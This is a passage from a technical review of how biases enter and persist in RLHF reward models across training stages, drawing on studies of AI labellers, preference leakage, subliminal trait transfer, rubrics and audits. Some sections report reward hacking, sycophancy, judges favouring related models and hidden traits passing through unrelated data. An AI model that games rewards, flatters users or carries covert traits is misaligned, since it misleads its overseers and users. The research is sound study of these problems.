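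An AI-feedback stage differs from other late stages because the labeller, like the reward model, is built on a pretrained language model. The labeller's bias may therefore resemble the one already in the reward model's weights, which would make its labels less useful for correcting that bias.

### Errors that the labeller shares

Suppose the label is a probability $q$ that the first answer is better, and the reward model predicts $P$. The push on the score gap is then proportional to

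$$q - P$$

When two answers are equally good but the AI labeller and the reward model both favour the style of one by 80 to 20, the push is zero because the two models already agree. Adding more such pairs doesn't change the reward model's preference. Evenly split human labels would give a push of −0.3, away from the favoured style.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. A labeller from another company is therefore only partly independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the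 confident errors of a specialised judging model from a different vendor. However, some of those "errors" may come from disagreement among the human raters, and the study could not separate the causes.

A labeller's slight but consistent lean can also become a large bias, depending on how the developer records the labels. If the labeller gives the longer of two equal answers a 60 percent chance of being better, and the developer records that probability, the target gap is 0.41. If the developer records only the likelier answer, the longer one wins every such pair, and the target gap has no upper limit. *Constitutional AI* avoided this by training on the labeller's probabilities. Human annotators who lean the same way on average would disagree on individual pairs, which also keeps the target finite.

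### Style, length and answer order

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges and found, for example, that they preferred structured answers 89.5 percent of the time and verbose ones 60.1 percent of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models went against the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons.

Evidence on length is less clear. For *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected 5,364 answers from nine language models, had three people rate each answer, and used the same nine models as judges. The AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared after accounting for the human ratings. These data suggest that AI labels would mostly repeat people's existing length preference, so they would do little to help a developer remove a length bias left by web votes.

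Answer order has a large effect on AI judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Random noise can't explain a rate this high. If a judge picks one answer with probability $p$ whatever the order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50 percent.

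A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot learn to prefer whichever answer comes first. If the answers are shown in random order, the labeller's order bias adds noise to the labels and weakens the other signals in them. The order bias becomes a style bias only if one kind of answer tends to come first, as when a developer always lists the stronger model's answer first.

### Favouring related models

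Awuni and colleagues also measured whether judges favour answers from their own family, though no judge rated its own output. They compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Support is the average share of comparisons won, with reversed verdicts counted as ties. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen looks highly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

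| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The advantage remained after controlling for human judgements of quality on a subset of the answers. Much of it seems to come from familiarity. Judges assigned about twice the probability, on average, to the words of same-family answers, and accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61 percent. In the experiments on base models, most reward models also tended to score common words higher. A labeller and a reward model from the same family may therefore both favour text that their shared pretraining makes predictable.

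Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured outputs from their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 even rated its own answers lower than human scores justified. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used a selection task with no stylistic clues to authorship. Most judges appeared to prefer their own selections, but the preference disappeared after controls for quality and each judge's severity. Telling judges that a selection was their own still raised its score in many cases. Preference labelling normally hides authorship, so style is the more likely source of bias there.

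### Preference leakage

An AI labeller can also favour a model trained on answers from the labeller itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage, in a paper of that name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

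For each student in a pair, the leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the win rates from both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student a 60 percent win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40 percent, the average is 50 and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6 percent between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same features, their shared bias cancels out of the score, so a score near zero doesn't prove that both are fair judges.

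Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the model that wrote the training answers and the judge:

| Relation between answer writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

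The score also rose with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. In a separate test, rewriting the students' answers to neutralise their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralising their format cut it to 9.8 percent. So the students had picked up features of style and format that their teachers then favoured.

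One condition is closer to AI feedback. In it, the large models only labelled pairs of answers, and the student learned from those labels through DPO. Leakage fell to 5.2 percent. Labels seem to carry much less of a labeller's style than full answers do, though the training methods also differed. When one model both writes the candidate answers and labels them, as is common for synthetic data, its style can reach the student through both the answers and the labels.

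### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves, say, cats, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

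Labels can carry such a trait as well. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write five number sequences per prompt. Using a second copy of the model as the judge, they measured how much more probable each sequence became when a prompt told the judge that it loved a certain animal. They labelled the sequence with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. After DPO, students trained on these labels and students trained on the reversed labels differed in their preference for the animal by about 13 points for cats and lions, but only 1.4 for pandas.

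That procedure isolates the trait by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which real pipelines don't do. Another version instead had a judge prompted to love an animal choose between two sequences by naming one, much as the labeller in *Constitutional AI* chose between (A) and (B). The students didn't shift in the expected direction for any of the three animals. Results were mixed when the judge's preference was trained in rather than prompted.

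In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's full score as the reward. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal scored the text. Kim and Choi established that the preference transferred to the student in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, animal pair and type of text. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals, the transfer disappeared.

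When they changed the judge, they detected no transfer from judges of the other model family, or from 8-billion-parameter judges, including those of the student's own family. The larger judges still had the preference, but it raised their scores for different strings, which didn't move the student in the same direction. So belonging to the same model family is not enough for transfer. A developer who labels with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model probably faces more risk from shared stylistic preferences than from subliminal learning. The risk of subliminal learning is greater when the labeller and the reward model start from the same checkpoint.

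Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. In their tests, it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about a favourite animal with the system prompt used in training, but in 13 percent without a system prompt. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on part of a visual preference, and more labels could pass on more of it.

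None of these students was a scalar reward model. A new scoring layer starts with no preference for any animal, and to acquire one it would have to connect a pattern in number lists with scores for ordinary answers. The shared layers below it make that possible, but the evidence so far, including the small political drift Liu and colleagues found in distilled models, comes from models that write text.

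### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the cycle of writing answers, labelling them, retraining the reward model and training the policy. Whether a bias grows depends on how much of the current model's bias reappears in the next labels. Suppose the labels' bias is $a + s\,b$, where $a$ is the labeller's own fixed bias, $b$ is the model's current bias and $s$ is the share of $b$ that the labels reproduce. Putting this into the recursion gives

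$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \rho\,\big[a-(1-s)\,b\big]$$

If $s$ is below 1, the bias settles at $a/(1-s)$, and $\rho$ affects only how quickly it settles. If $s=1$, the bias keeps growing. With $a=0.1$, it settles at 0.1 when the labels are independent of the model ($s=0$), at 0.2 when $s=0.5$, and at 1.0 when $s=0.9$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the independent case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled new answers in each of four rounds, in place of human annotators. The reward models trained on its labels had only 70 or 160 million parameters and restarted from the same checkpoint each round. The gap between their scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, with little further gain after the third. Training on the pooled labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, but a small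 gap remained in every design.

Errors in the reward model therefore shrank when a fixed, reliable source kept correcting them. But the gold model both labelled the preferences and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect any bias in the labeller itself. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint each round did best, while those that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

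A bias can also grow when the labeller doesn't share it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", and had GPT-4.1 rank its answers. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, but the reward model trained on its rankings did. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 percent to nearly all. Existing remedies, including repeated rounds of RLHF, either failed to solve the problem or lowered answer quality.

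Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. Under supervised training, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which they defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

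Under DPO, the traits grew reliably when each round continued from the last model, and mostly did not when each round restarted from the original. This fits the DPO formula, in which each round with a fresh reference adds to the old preference. The set-up was also extreme, because the newest model's answer was always preferred to the original model's. Magistrali and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a second round with their number sequences. The trait became stronger under supervised training, from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions, and weaker under DPO, from 13.2 to 9.6. Their test covered only two rounds and three animals, which is too little to settle the matter.

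A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't accumulate bias in its weights if it restarts from its base model each round, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. The bias can still return through the data if the policy's new answers or the labeller's judgements reflect the previous reward model.

### When AI labels are as good as human ones

Human labels are noisy. In *RMB* (2024), a reward-model benchmark, human annotators agreed with one another on 70 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, AI judges matched them 76 to 85 percent of the time on helpfulness and 86 to 98 percent on harmlessness, depending on the judge and method. Unanimous pairs are easier to judge, so these figures overstate the AI judges' overall accuracy, but they suggest that AI labels can be about as reliable as a single person's.

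The *WorldPM* results from the section on web votes also give no sign that AI labels make style bias worse. Among 7-billion-parameter models not first trained on web votes, style misled the one trained on GPT-4's labels about as much as those trained on human labels, though the datasets differ in size and content.

Less noise in the labels helps only if the errors aren't systematic. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement among people, but it also makes it easier for the reward model to learn a labeller's consistent bias. Human labels are then most useful for estimating that bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) found that using human labels to correct the bias in AI labels gave better results than mixing the two.

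### Written principles and rubrics

A developer can also tell the labeller what to value. *RewardAnything* (2025) tested whether reward models that follow written principles avoid the common failure of preferring a detailed but wrong answer to a short correct one. Principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

An AI labeller told to follow a principle may still produce labels that go against it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models guided by the constitution ranked candidate answers, and the researchers fitted a weight to each item to predict the rankings. Despite the written principles, the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). After the researchers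 changed the weights to penalise sycophancy, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

Another experiment used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, but rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it. A standard reward model can use anything in the text to predict the labels, while a rubric reward can use only the scores on its items. If no item measures gender, the bias can get through only where an item's scores happen to correlate with gender. This restriction would also limit a bias inherited from the base model's representations, but it doesn't remove a bias in the judge that scores the items.

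Rubrics tend to favour longer answers. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they give most of their weight to things an answer should contain, so a policy can score higher by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing one bias can shift a policy's optimisation to a correlated one. For example, penalising length may push the policy towards sycophancy or a confident tone.

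### Which biases this stage is likely to change

AI feedback should correct an inherited bias when the labeller has less of that bias than the reward model and the answers in each pair differ in the feature the bias favours. A labeller from another model lineage is a better choice, especially when the bias is a preference for one family's style. A Llama labeller would probably counteract value biases such as Gemma's preference for communion, but only if the answers being compared differ in those values.

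Length and heavy formatting biases are harder to correct by changing labellers, because the web votes, human annotators and AI judges in these studies all tended to favour at least one of the two. An AI-labelled stage is therefore more likely to repeat these biases. It could plausibly enlarge them when the labeller's bias is stronger than the inherited one, when hard labels record a slight preference as a unanimous one, or when each round's labels depend on the previous round's model. Formatting meets the first condition most clearly, because the AI judges strongly preferred structured answers.

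## Which biases remain in released reward models and open pipelines

An audit of a finished reward model can show which biases remain after all its training stages, but not which stage introduced them. For example, a half-point bonus for long answers could be what remains of a larger bonus learned from web votes, or it could come entirely from the last set of labels, and the scores would look the same either way. Comparing related models gives some evidence of where a bias came from.

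### A length bias that changed direction

Fein and colleagues audited five released reward models. Three belong to Skywork's second series and share a training pipeline but have different base models. The fourth is a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, is older and smaller and is built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, they had a Llama model solve school mathematics problems and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length for each problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions, increasing their average length from 171 words to 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it sees the short or the long version. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction explained below.

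| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long one wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward length. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of the same length, but when the lengths differ it usually picks the longer one. The four newer models more often reject a correct solution when it is long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. If so, the later labels replaced the original bias with its opposite. Some of the penalty may be deserved, though, because an 8-billion-parameter model told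 to pad a solution may also make it worse.

The direction of the length effect also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, the newer models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may be better there. A developer who looked at only one of these tests could conclude that the old bias had survived or that training had reversed it, depending on the test.

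### Hedging, option order and agreement

All five models penalise uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the rate at which the models preferred it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging did not help wrong answers either. On mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated confidently only 0.7 percent of the time.

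A scalar reward model can react to the order of the options listed in a question, even though it can't favour whichever of two answers comes first. As the correct option moved between positions A and D in mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without help, then added a wrong suggestion from a user. The Skywork Qwen 8B model preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24 percent of the time. The figure was 31 percent for Skywork Llama, 43 percent for the small Skywork Qwen, 58 percent for Ai2's model and 63 percent for DeBERTa.

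Comparing the three Skywork models approximates the experiments that change the base model and hold the preference data fixed. The models show the same biases in the same direction but to different degrees, and the base model probably explains much of that difference. The shared direction could come from Skywork's preference data or from something Llama and Qwen have in common, and the audit can't separate the two.

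### What a linear correction can remove

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. They took the model's internal state at the end of each answer, averaged it over long answers and over short ones, and used the difference as a "length direction". Scaled to a length of one, this direction is $p$. The correction removes the part of each new state $h$ that lies along it:

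$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in most experiments. If an answer's state extends 2 units along $p$ and a linear scoring layer gives 0.4 points per unit, the full correction lowers the score by 0.8 points. The same method works for hedging and option order, with different example pairs.

The correction closed much of the length gap in the table and reduced the average penalty for hedging to about zero. With several corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The benefits varied by model. The variation from option order in mathematics fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but did not fall for Skywork Llama. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to general requests, the length correction improved four models' choices but worsened those of Ai2's model. In a similar test on mathematics, average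 accuracy rose by 0.7 points, almost entirely because of DeBERTa.

The method did not remove sycophancy cleanly. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it cut the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But on questions that the model got wrong on its own, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The model seems to represent both kinds of agreement similarly. A later training stage could have the same problem, because training pairs that penalise sycophancy may also teach the model to reject correct suggestions.

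Even a correction that works on the reward model can cause problems in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Skywork Llama reward model and a length penalty. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty. The paper also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted the problem elsewhere. Such evidence has to include answers from a policy optimised against the corrected reward. Preference data aimed at a single bias, such as Skywork's and Ai2's data against length bias, would need the same test.

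### Rewarding a familiar chatbot's style

The audit's fifth bias concerns the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37.

The published correlations point towards the preference data, rather than inherited weights, as the main source of this bias. If inherited weights were the main source, each reward model should favour text typical of its own base model. Instead, all five correlated most positively with text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the two Skywork models built on Qwen 3 favoured text typical of Llama 3.1 8B (correlations of 0.17 and 0.10) over text typical of their own base models (0.06 and −0.05). However, text that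 resembles Qwen 2.5's may also be better on average.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, show how preference data can teach such a bias. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model 25 times, each time on a different sample of users from a human preference dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. They defined memorisation as

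$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct}\,|\,\text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct}\,|\,\text{pair held out})$$

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, has a memorisation score of 0.5.

One of the two datasets contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the identity of the chatbots was among the strongest predictors of how the reward models behaved. The models had learned which chatbots' styles people usually liked, and they memorised the exceptions. Likewise, they favoured longer answers in new pairs but memorised the training pairs in which the shorter answer had won. In the other dataset, the models memorised the choices of users from a second round of recruitment, which had targeted people with less education.

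A bias could plausibly become masked this way. For example, a developer might add pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and the reward model might learn to rank those pairs correctly but still score longer answers higher on new prompts. The held-out estimates are noisy because each relies on only five models, but Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a larger Llama model.

### Political lean and group opinions

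*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reported a political lean in reward models before most of this work. The study used 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 had written on matching topics. Three released reward models, including OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

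Human annotators' opinions could explain this left lean, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on true and false statements instead. They used three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets, and removed the few examples with political content. Eleven of the twelve reward models still leaned left, and the larger ones usually leaned further. On taxation, however, the models gave right-leaning statements higher scores. To check whether wording was responsible, the researchers trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three.

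They did not explain the source of the lean. Training on science questions doesn't directly teach a view on labour unions, but the base model may represent true statements and some left-leaning ones in similar ways, so that training on truth would raise the scores of both. Repeating the experiment on several model families, as Christian and colleagues did for agency and communion, would help to test this.

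Later work compared reward models with the opinions of real groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the agreement is

$$\text{alignment} = 1-\frac{\text{distance}}{N-1}$$

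where the distance is how far, on average, the probability must move along the scale to match the group. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the reward model puts all its probability on the second, the alignment is 0.67.

The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The models aligned most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less with people with more extreme political views.

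This seems to conflict with the left lean, especially since two of the reward models appear in both studies, but the studies use different measures. A reward model that scores all the options similarly produces nearly even probabilities, which best match the most divided group. The shared order may therefore partly reflect how divided each group is, rather than whose opinions the reward models favour.

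The reward models differed in how they scored stereotypes. On a test with the options "stereotyped", "unstereotyped" and "unknown", the DeBERTa model tended to favor stereotyped answers, while two models built on Pythia tended to favor "unknown". Describing a demographic group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views. Most of these results date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

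### Dialect

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for penalties on African American Vernacular English (AAVE) throughout language modelling by comparing AAVE texts with standard American English versions that differ only in dialect. Tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model to read, needed about 0.07 more pieces per word for AAVE. Nine pretrained models gave each piece of AAVE text, on average, a little over half as much probability. Instruction-tuned models were about three points less accurate on reasoning problems written in AAVE.

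When the same problem was written in standard English and in AAVE, the two versions' gradients (the weight changes that a text would cause in training) had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. If reward-model training behaves similarly, a correction learned from pairs in standard English may carry over poorly to AAVE.

The ten reward models in the study had no consistent preference between standard English and AAVE. Elle gave them each problem in both dialects, with the same correct answer. Scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on programming problems but 0.14 points higher for AAVE on planning problems. A reward model that Ai2 built on a pretrained Llama favoured standard English by 0.41 points, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAVE by 0.19.

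These gaps are hard to interpret because they compare scores across two different prompts. Neither Bradley-Terry training nor reinforcement learning depends on how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. The gaps could therefore change sign without changing how the model ranks answers to the same prompt, and they would do little to push a policy toward or away from a dialect.

A second test kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. Single words or word pieces found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". But these words differ in meaning as well as dialect. A clearer test would take one prompt and score full answers to it in both dialects.

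Elle concludes that the dialect penalty accumulates across the stages. The measurements show gaps at several stages, but they use different units and don't follow a single model from start to finish. They don't show how much of an early gap reaches the reward model, and as Elle notes, a study without training can't identify where the gap arose.

### An earlier and a later version of one reward model

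OpenAssistant released more than one version of its DeBERTa reward model, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It trained the earlier version on comparisons of summaries, web-researched answers and responses to instructions, and the later one on these plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF answers for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward with the others held constant.

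| Feature | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The two versions' scores cover similar ranges, so a change of scale doesn't explain these shifts. The new data reversed the penalty on harmless answers, but more than half of the bonus for eloquence remained. This looks like partial persistence, but the later version also trained on the old comparisons, which could have sustained the eloquence bonus. A version trained first on the old data and then only on HH-RLHF would be a better test.

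Agreement with the human choices in HH-RLHF rose from 57 to 74 percent of pairs. Of the 26 percent still wrong, 18 percentage points had been wrong before and 8 had been right. Revel and colleagues call this 26 percent "alignment resistance", but earlier learning need not be the cause. Many of these pairs may have doubtful labels, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs that stayed right and only 34 percent of those that stayed wrong.

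### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Ai2's OLMo 3 is more useful for comparing training stages because its release includes the training data and a checkpoint after each stage, but it is a policy, not a reward model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter version through pretraining, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The researchers used 43,960 requests, each creating a conflict between two of 265 values. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer supported or opposed the two values, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the ratings into a score for every value. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning barely changed the scores.

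This pattern may partly reflect a change in how often the model refuses requests. For many safety-related values, a refusal scores highest on the test, so a model that refuses more will score higher on all of them. The researchers built a second version of the test without such refusals, and changes in the different values were still correlated, but less strongly.

The fall during DPO suggests that the data probably favoured compliance overall, even though Ai2 had curated it, because balanced pairs should leave a policy's preferences where they started. When the researchers traced one harmful change, in which the model learned to validate a user's delusions, the most influential pair favoured compliance. But the pair at the other end of the ranking favoured refusal, so individual examples don't explain the overall shift towards compliance.

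The small change in the last stage is weak evidence about RLHF, because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning used only tasks with checkable answers and no reward model trained on human preferences. There are also no control checkpoints that skipped a stage, so the fall during DPO might have been smaller if supervised fine-tuning had not first raised the safety scores.

It is also unclear whether a reward model would inherit these shifts from an OLMo 3 checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on checkpoints from the similar Tulu 3 pipeline but measured only their accuracy.

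## How to measure what each training stage contributed

How much a training stage contributed to a bias depends on the comparison used to measure it, even if we know every number exactly. In the invented three-stage example from the theory section, web votes gave the reward model a bias of 0.80, human tuning cut it to 0.44, and AI feedback raised it to 0.52. Three reasonable methods divide that final 0.52 differently among the stages.

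| Method | Web votes | Human tuning | AI feedback | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace what is left of each stage's input | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Remove one stage at a time | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Shapley values | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

### Three answers to three questions

Tracing measures how much of the bias added at each stage remains at the end of training. The web-vote bias started at 0.80. Human tuning kept 40 percent of it and AI feedback kept half of that, so 0.16 remains. The human labels added 0.12, of which 0.06 remains, and the AI labels added 0.30.

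Removal compares the finished model with one that skipped a stage. Without human tuning, AI feedback would have reduced the bias from 0.80 to 0.70, so human tuning's contribution is 0.52 − 0.70 = −0.18. The human labels were slightly biased, which is why tracing assigns human tuning a positive share, but training on them removed more bias than it added. The three removal results don't sum to 0.52 because each stage's effect on the bias depends on which other stages the model goes through.

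Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, a stage's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to each combination of the other stages. Calculating these values requires the final bias for all eight combinations of stages, with the stages kept in order and a starting bias of zero.

| Stages included | Final bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
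| Web votes | 0.80 |
| Human tuning | 0.12 |
| AI feedback | 0.30 |
| Web votes, human tuning | 0.44 |
| Web votes, AI feedback | 0.70 |
| Human tuning, AI feedback | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.52 |

For human tuning, the average gives a weight of one third to the cases where it is added to nothing or to both other stages, and one sixth to each case where it joins one other stage:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.12-0)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.44-0.80)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.36-0.30)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.52-0.70)=-0.07$$

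A developer deciding which labels to clean should use tracing. With unbiased human labels and otherwise identical training, the final bias would have been 0.46, lower by exactly the 0.06 traced to those labels. By this measure, cleaning the AI labels would help most. A developer deciding whether to keep a stage should use the removal figures. By those figures, dropping human tuning would make the bias worse. Shapley values suit an auditor who has to divide the whole bias among the teams responsible for the stages. They are a poor basis for deciding what to change, because they average over pipelines that nobody intends to build. For example, they assign 0.44 to web votes, although cleaning or removing that stage would lower the final bias by only 0.16.

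*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training data in general. Removing data, reweighting it and replacing it are different interventions, and an estimate for one doesn't justify using another.

Some of the bias depends on the order of the stages. If AI feedback came before human tuning in the example, the final bias would be 0.40 instead of 0.52. None of the three methods attributes this 0.12 difference to a stage.

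### The same tests at every checkpoint

The measurement that takes the least compute is to save the model after each stage and run the same bias tests on every checkpoint. In the example, this gives changes of +0.80, −0.36 and +0.08. For the last stage, the change equals the removal result, since the checkpoint before it is a model that skipped it. For earlier stages it doesn't, because removing one also changes what the later stages start from. The change also doesn't separate the bias a stage erases from the bias it adds. The AI feedback stage erased 0.22 of the old bias and added 0.30 of its own, which appears only as a rise of 0.08.

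Christian and colleagues have published the checkpoints and code from their controlled reward-model runs, so anyone could test the same models for length, dialect or sycophancy biases without training anything. The results would show whether the biases often tested by human comparisons fade faster than the preference for agency or communion.

Researchers should choose the test questions before looking at any checkpoint. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead selected instructions that a policy, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, failed early in supervised fine-tuning. It tracked them through later checkpoints and measured which parts of the prompt drove the wrong output. Supervised fine-tuning changed these patterns most and reinforcement learning changed them less. The paper notes that the tests suited supervised fine-tuning better, and that this stage came first, so it may have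 left few failures for later stages to correct. Selecting questions by early failure also skews the comparison, because some of those failures happened by chance and would have disappeared on a second try.

### Training again without a stage

Retraining is the most direct method, and it may take less compute than expected. To cover every combination of included and skipped stages in a three-stage pipeline, a developer can reuse saved checkpoints and, for each seed, train the first stage once, the second twice and the third four times. The first stage uses web votes, which are usually the largest dataset, so the largest stage usually runs only once per seed.

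Skipping a stage removes its data, but it also gives the model fewer updates and starts the next stage from different weights, perhaps with a different learning-rate schedule. To isolate the effect of the labels, the developer can keep the stage and replace its labels with ones that are balanced for the suspect feature. Comparing models trained on the original and balanced labels separates the effect of biased labels from the effect of further training.

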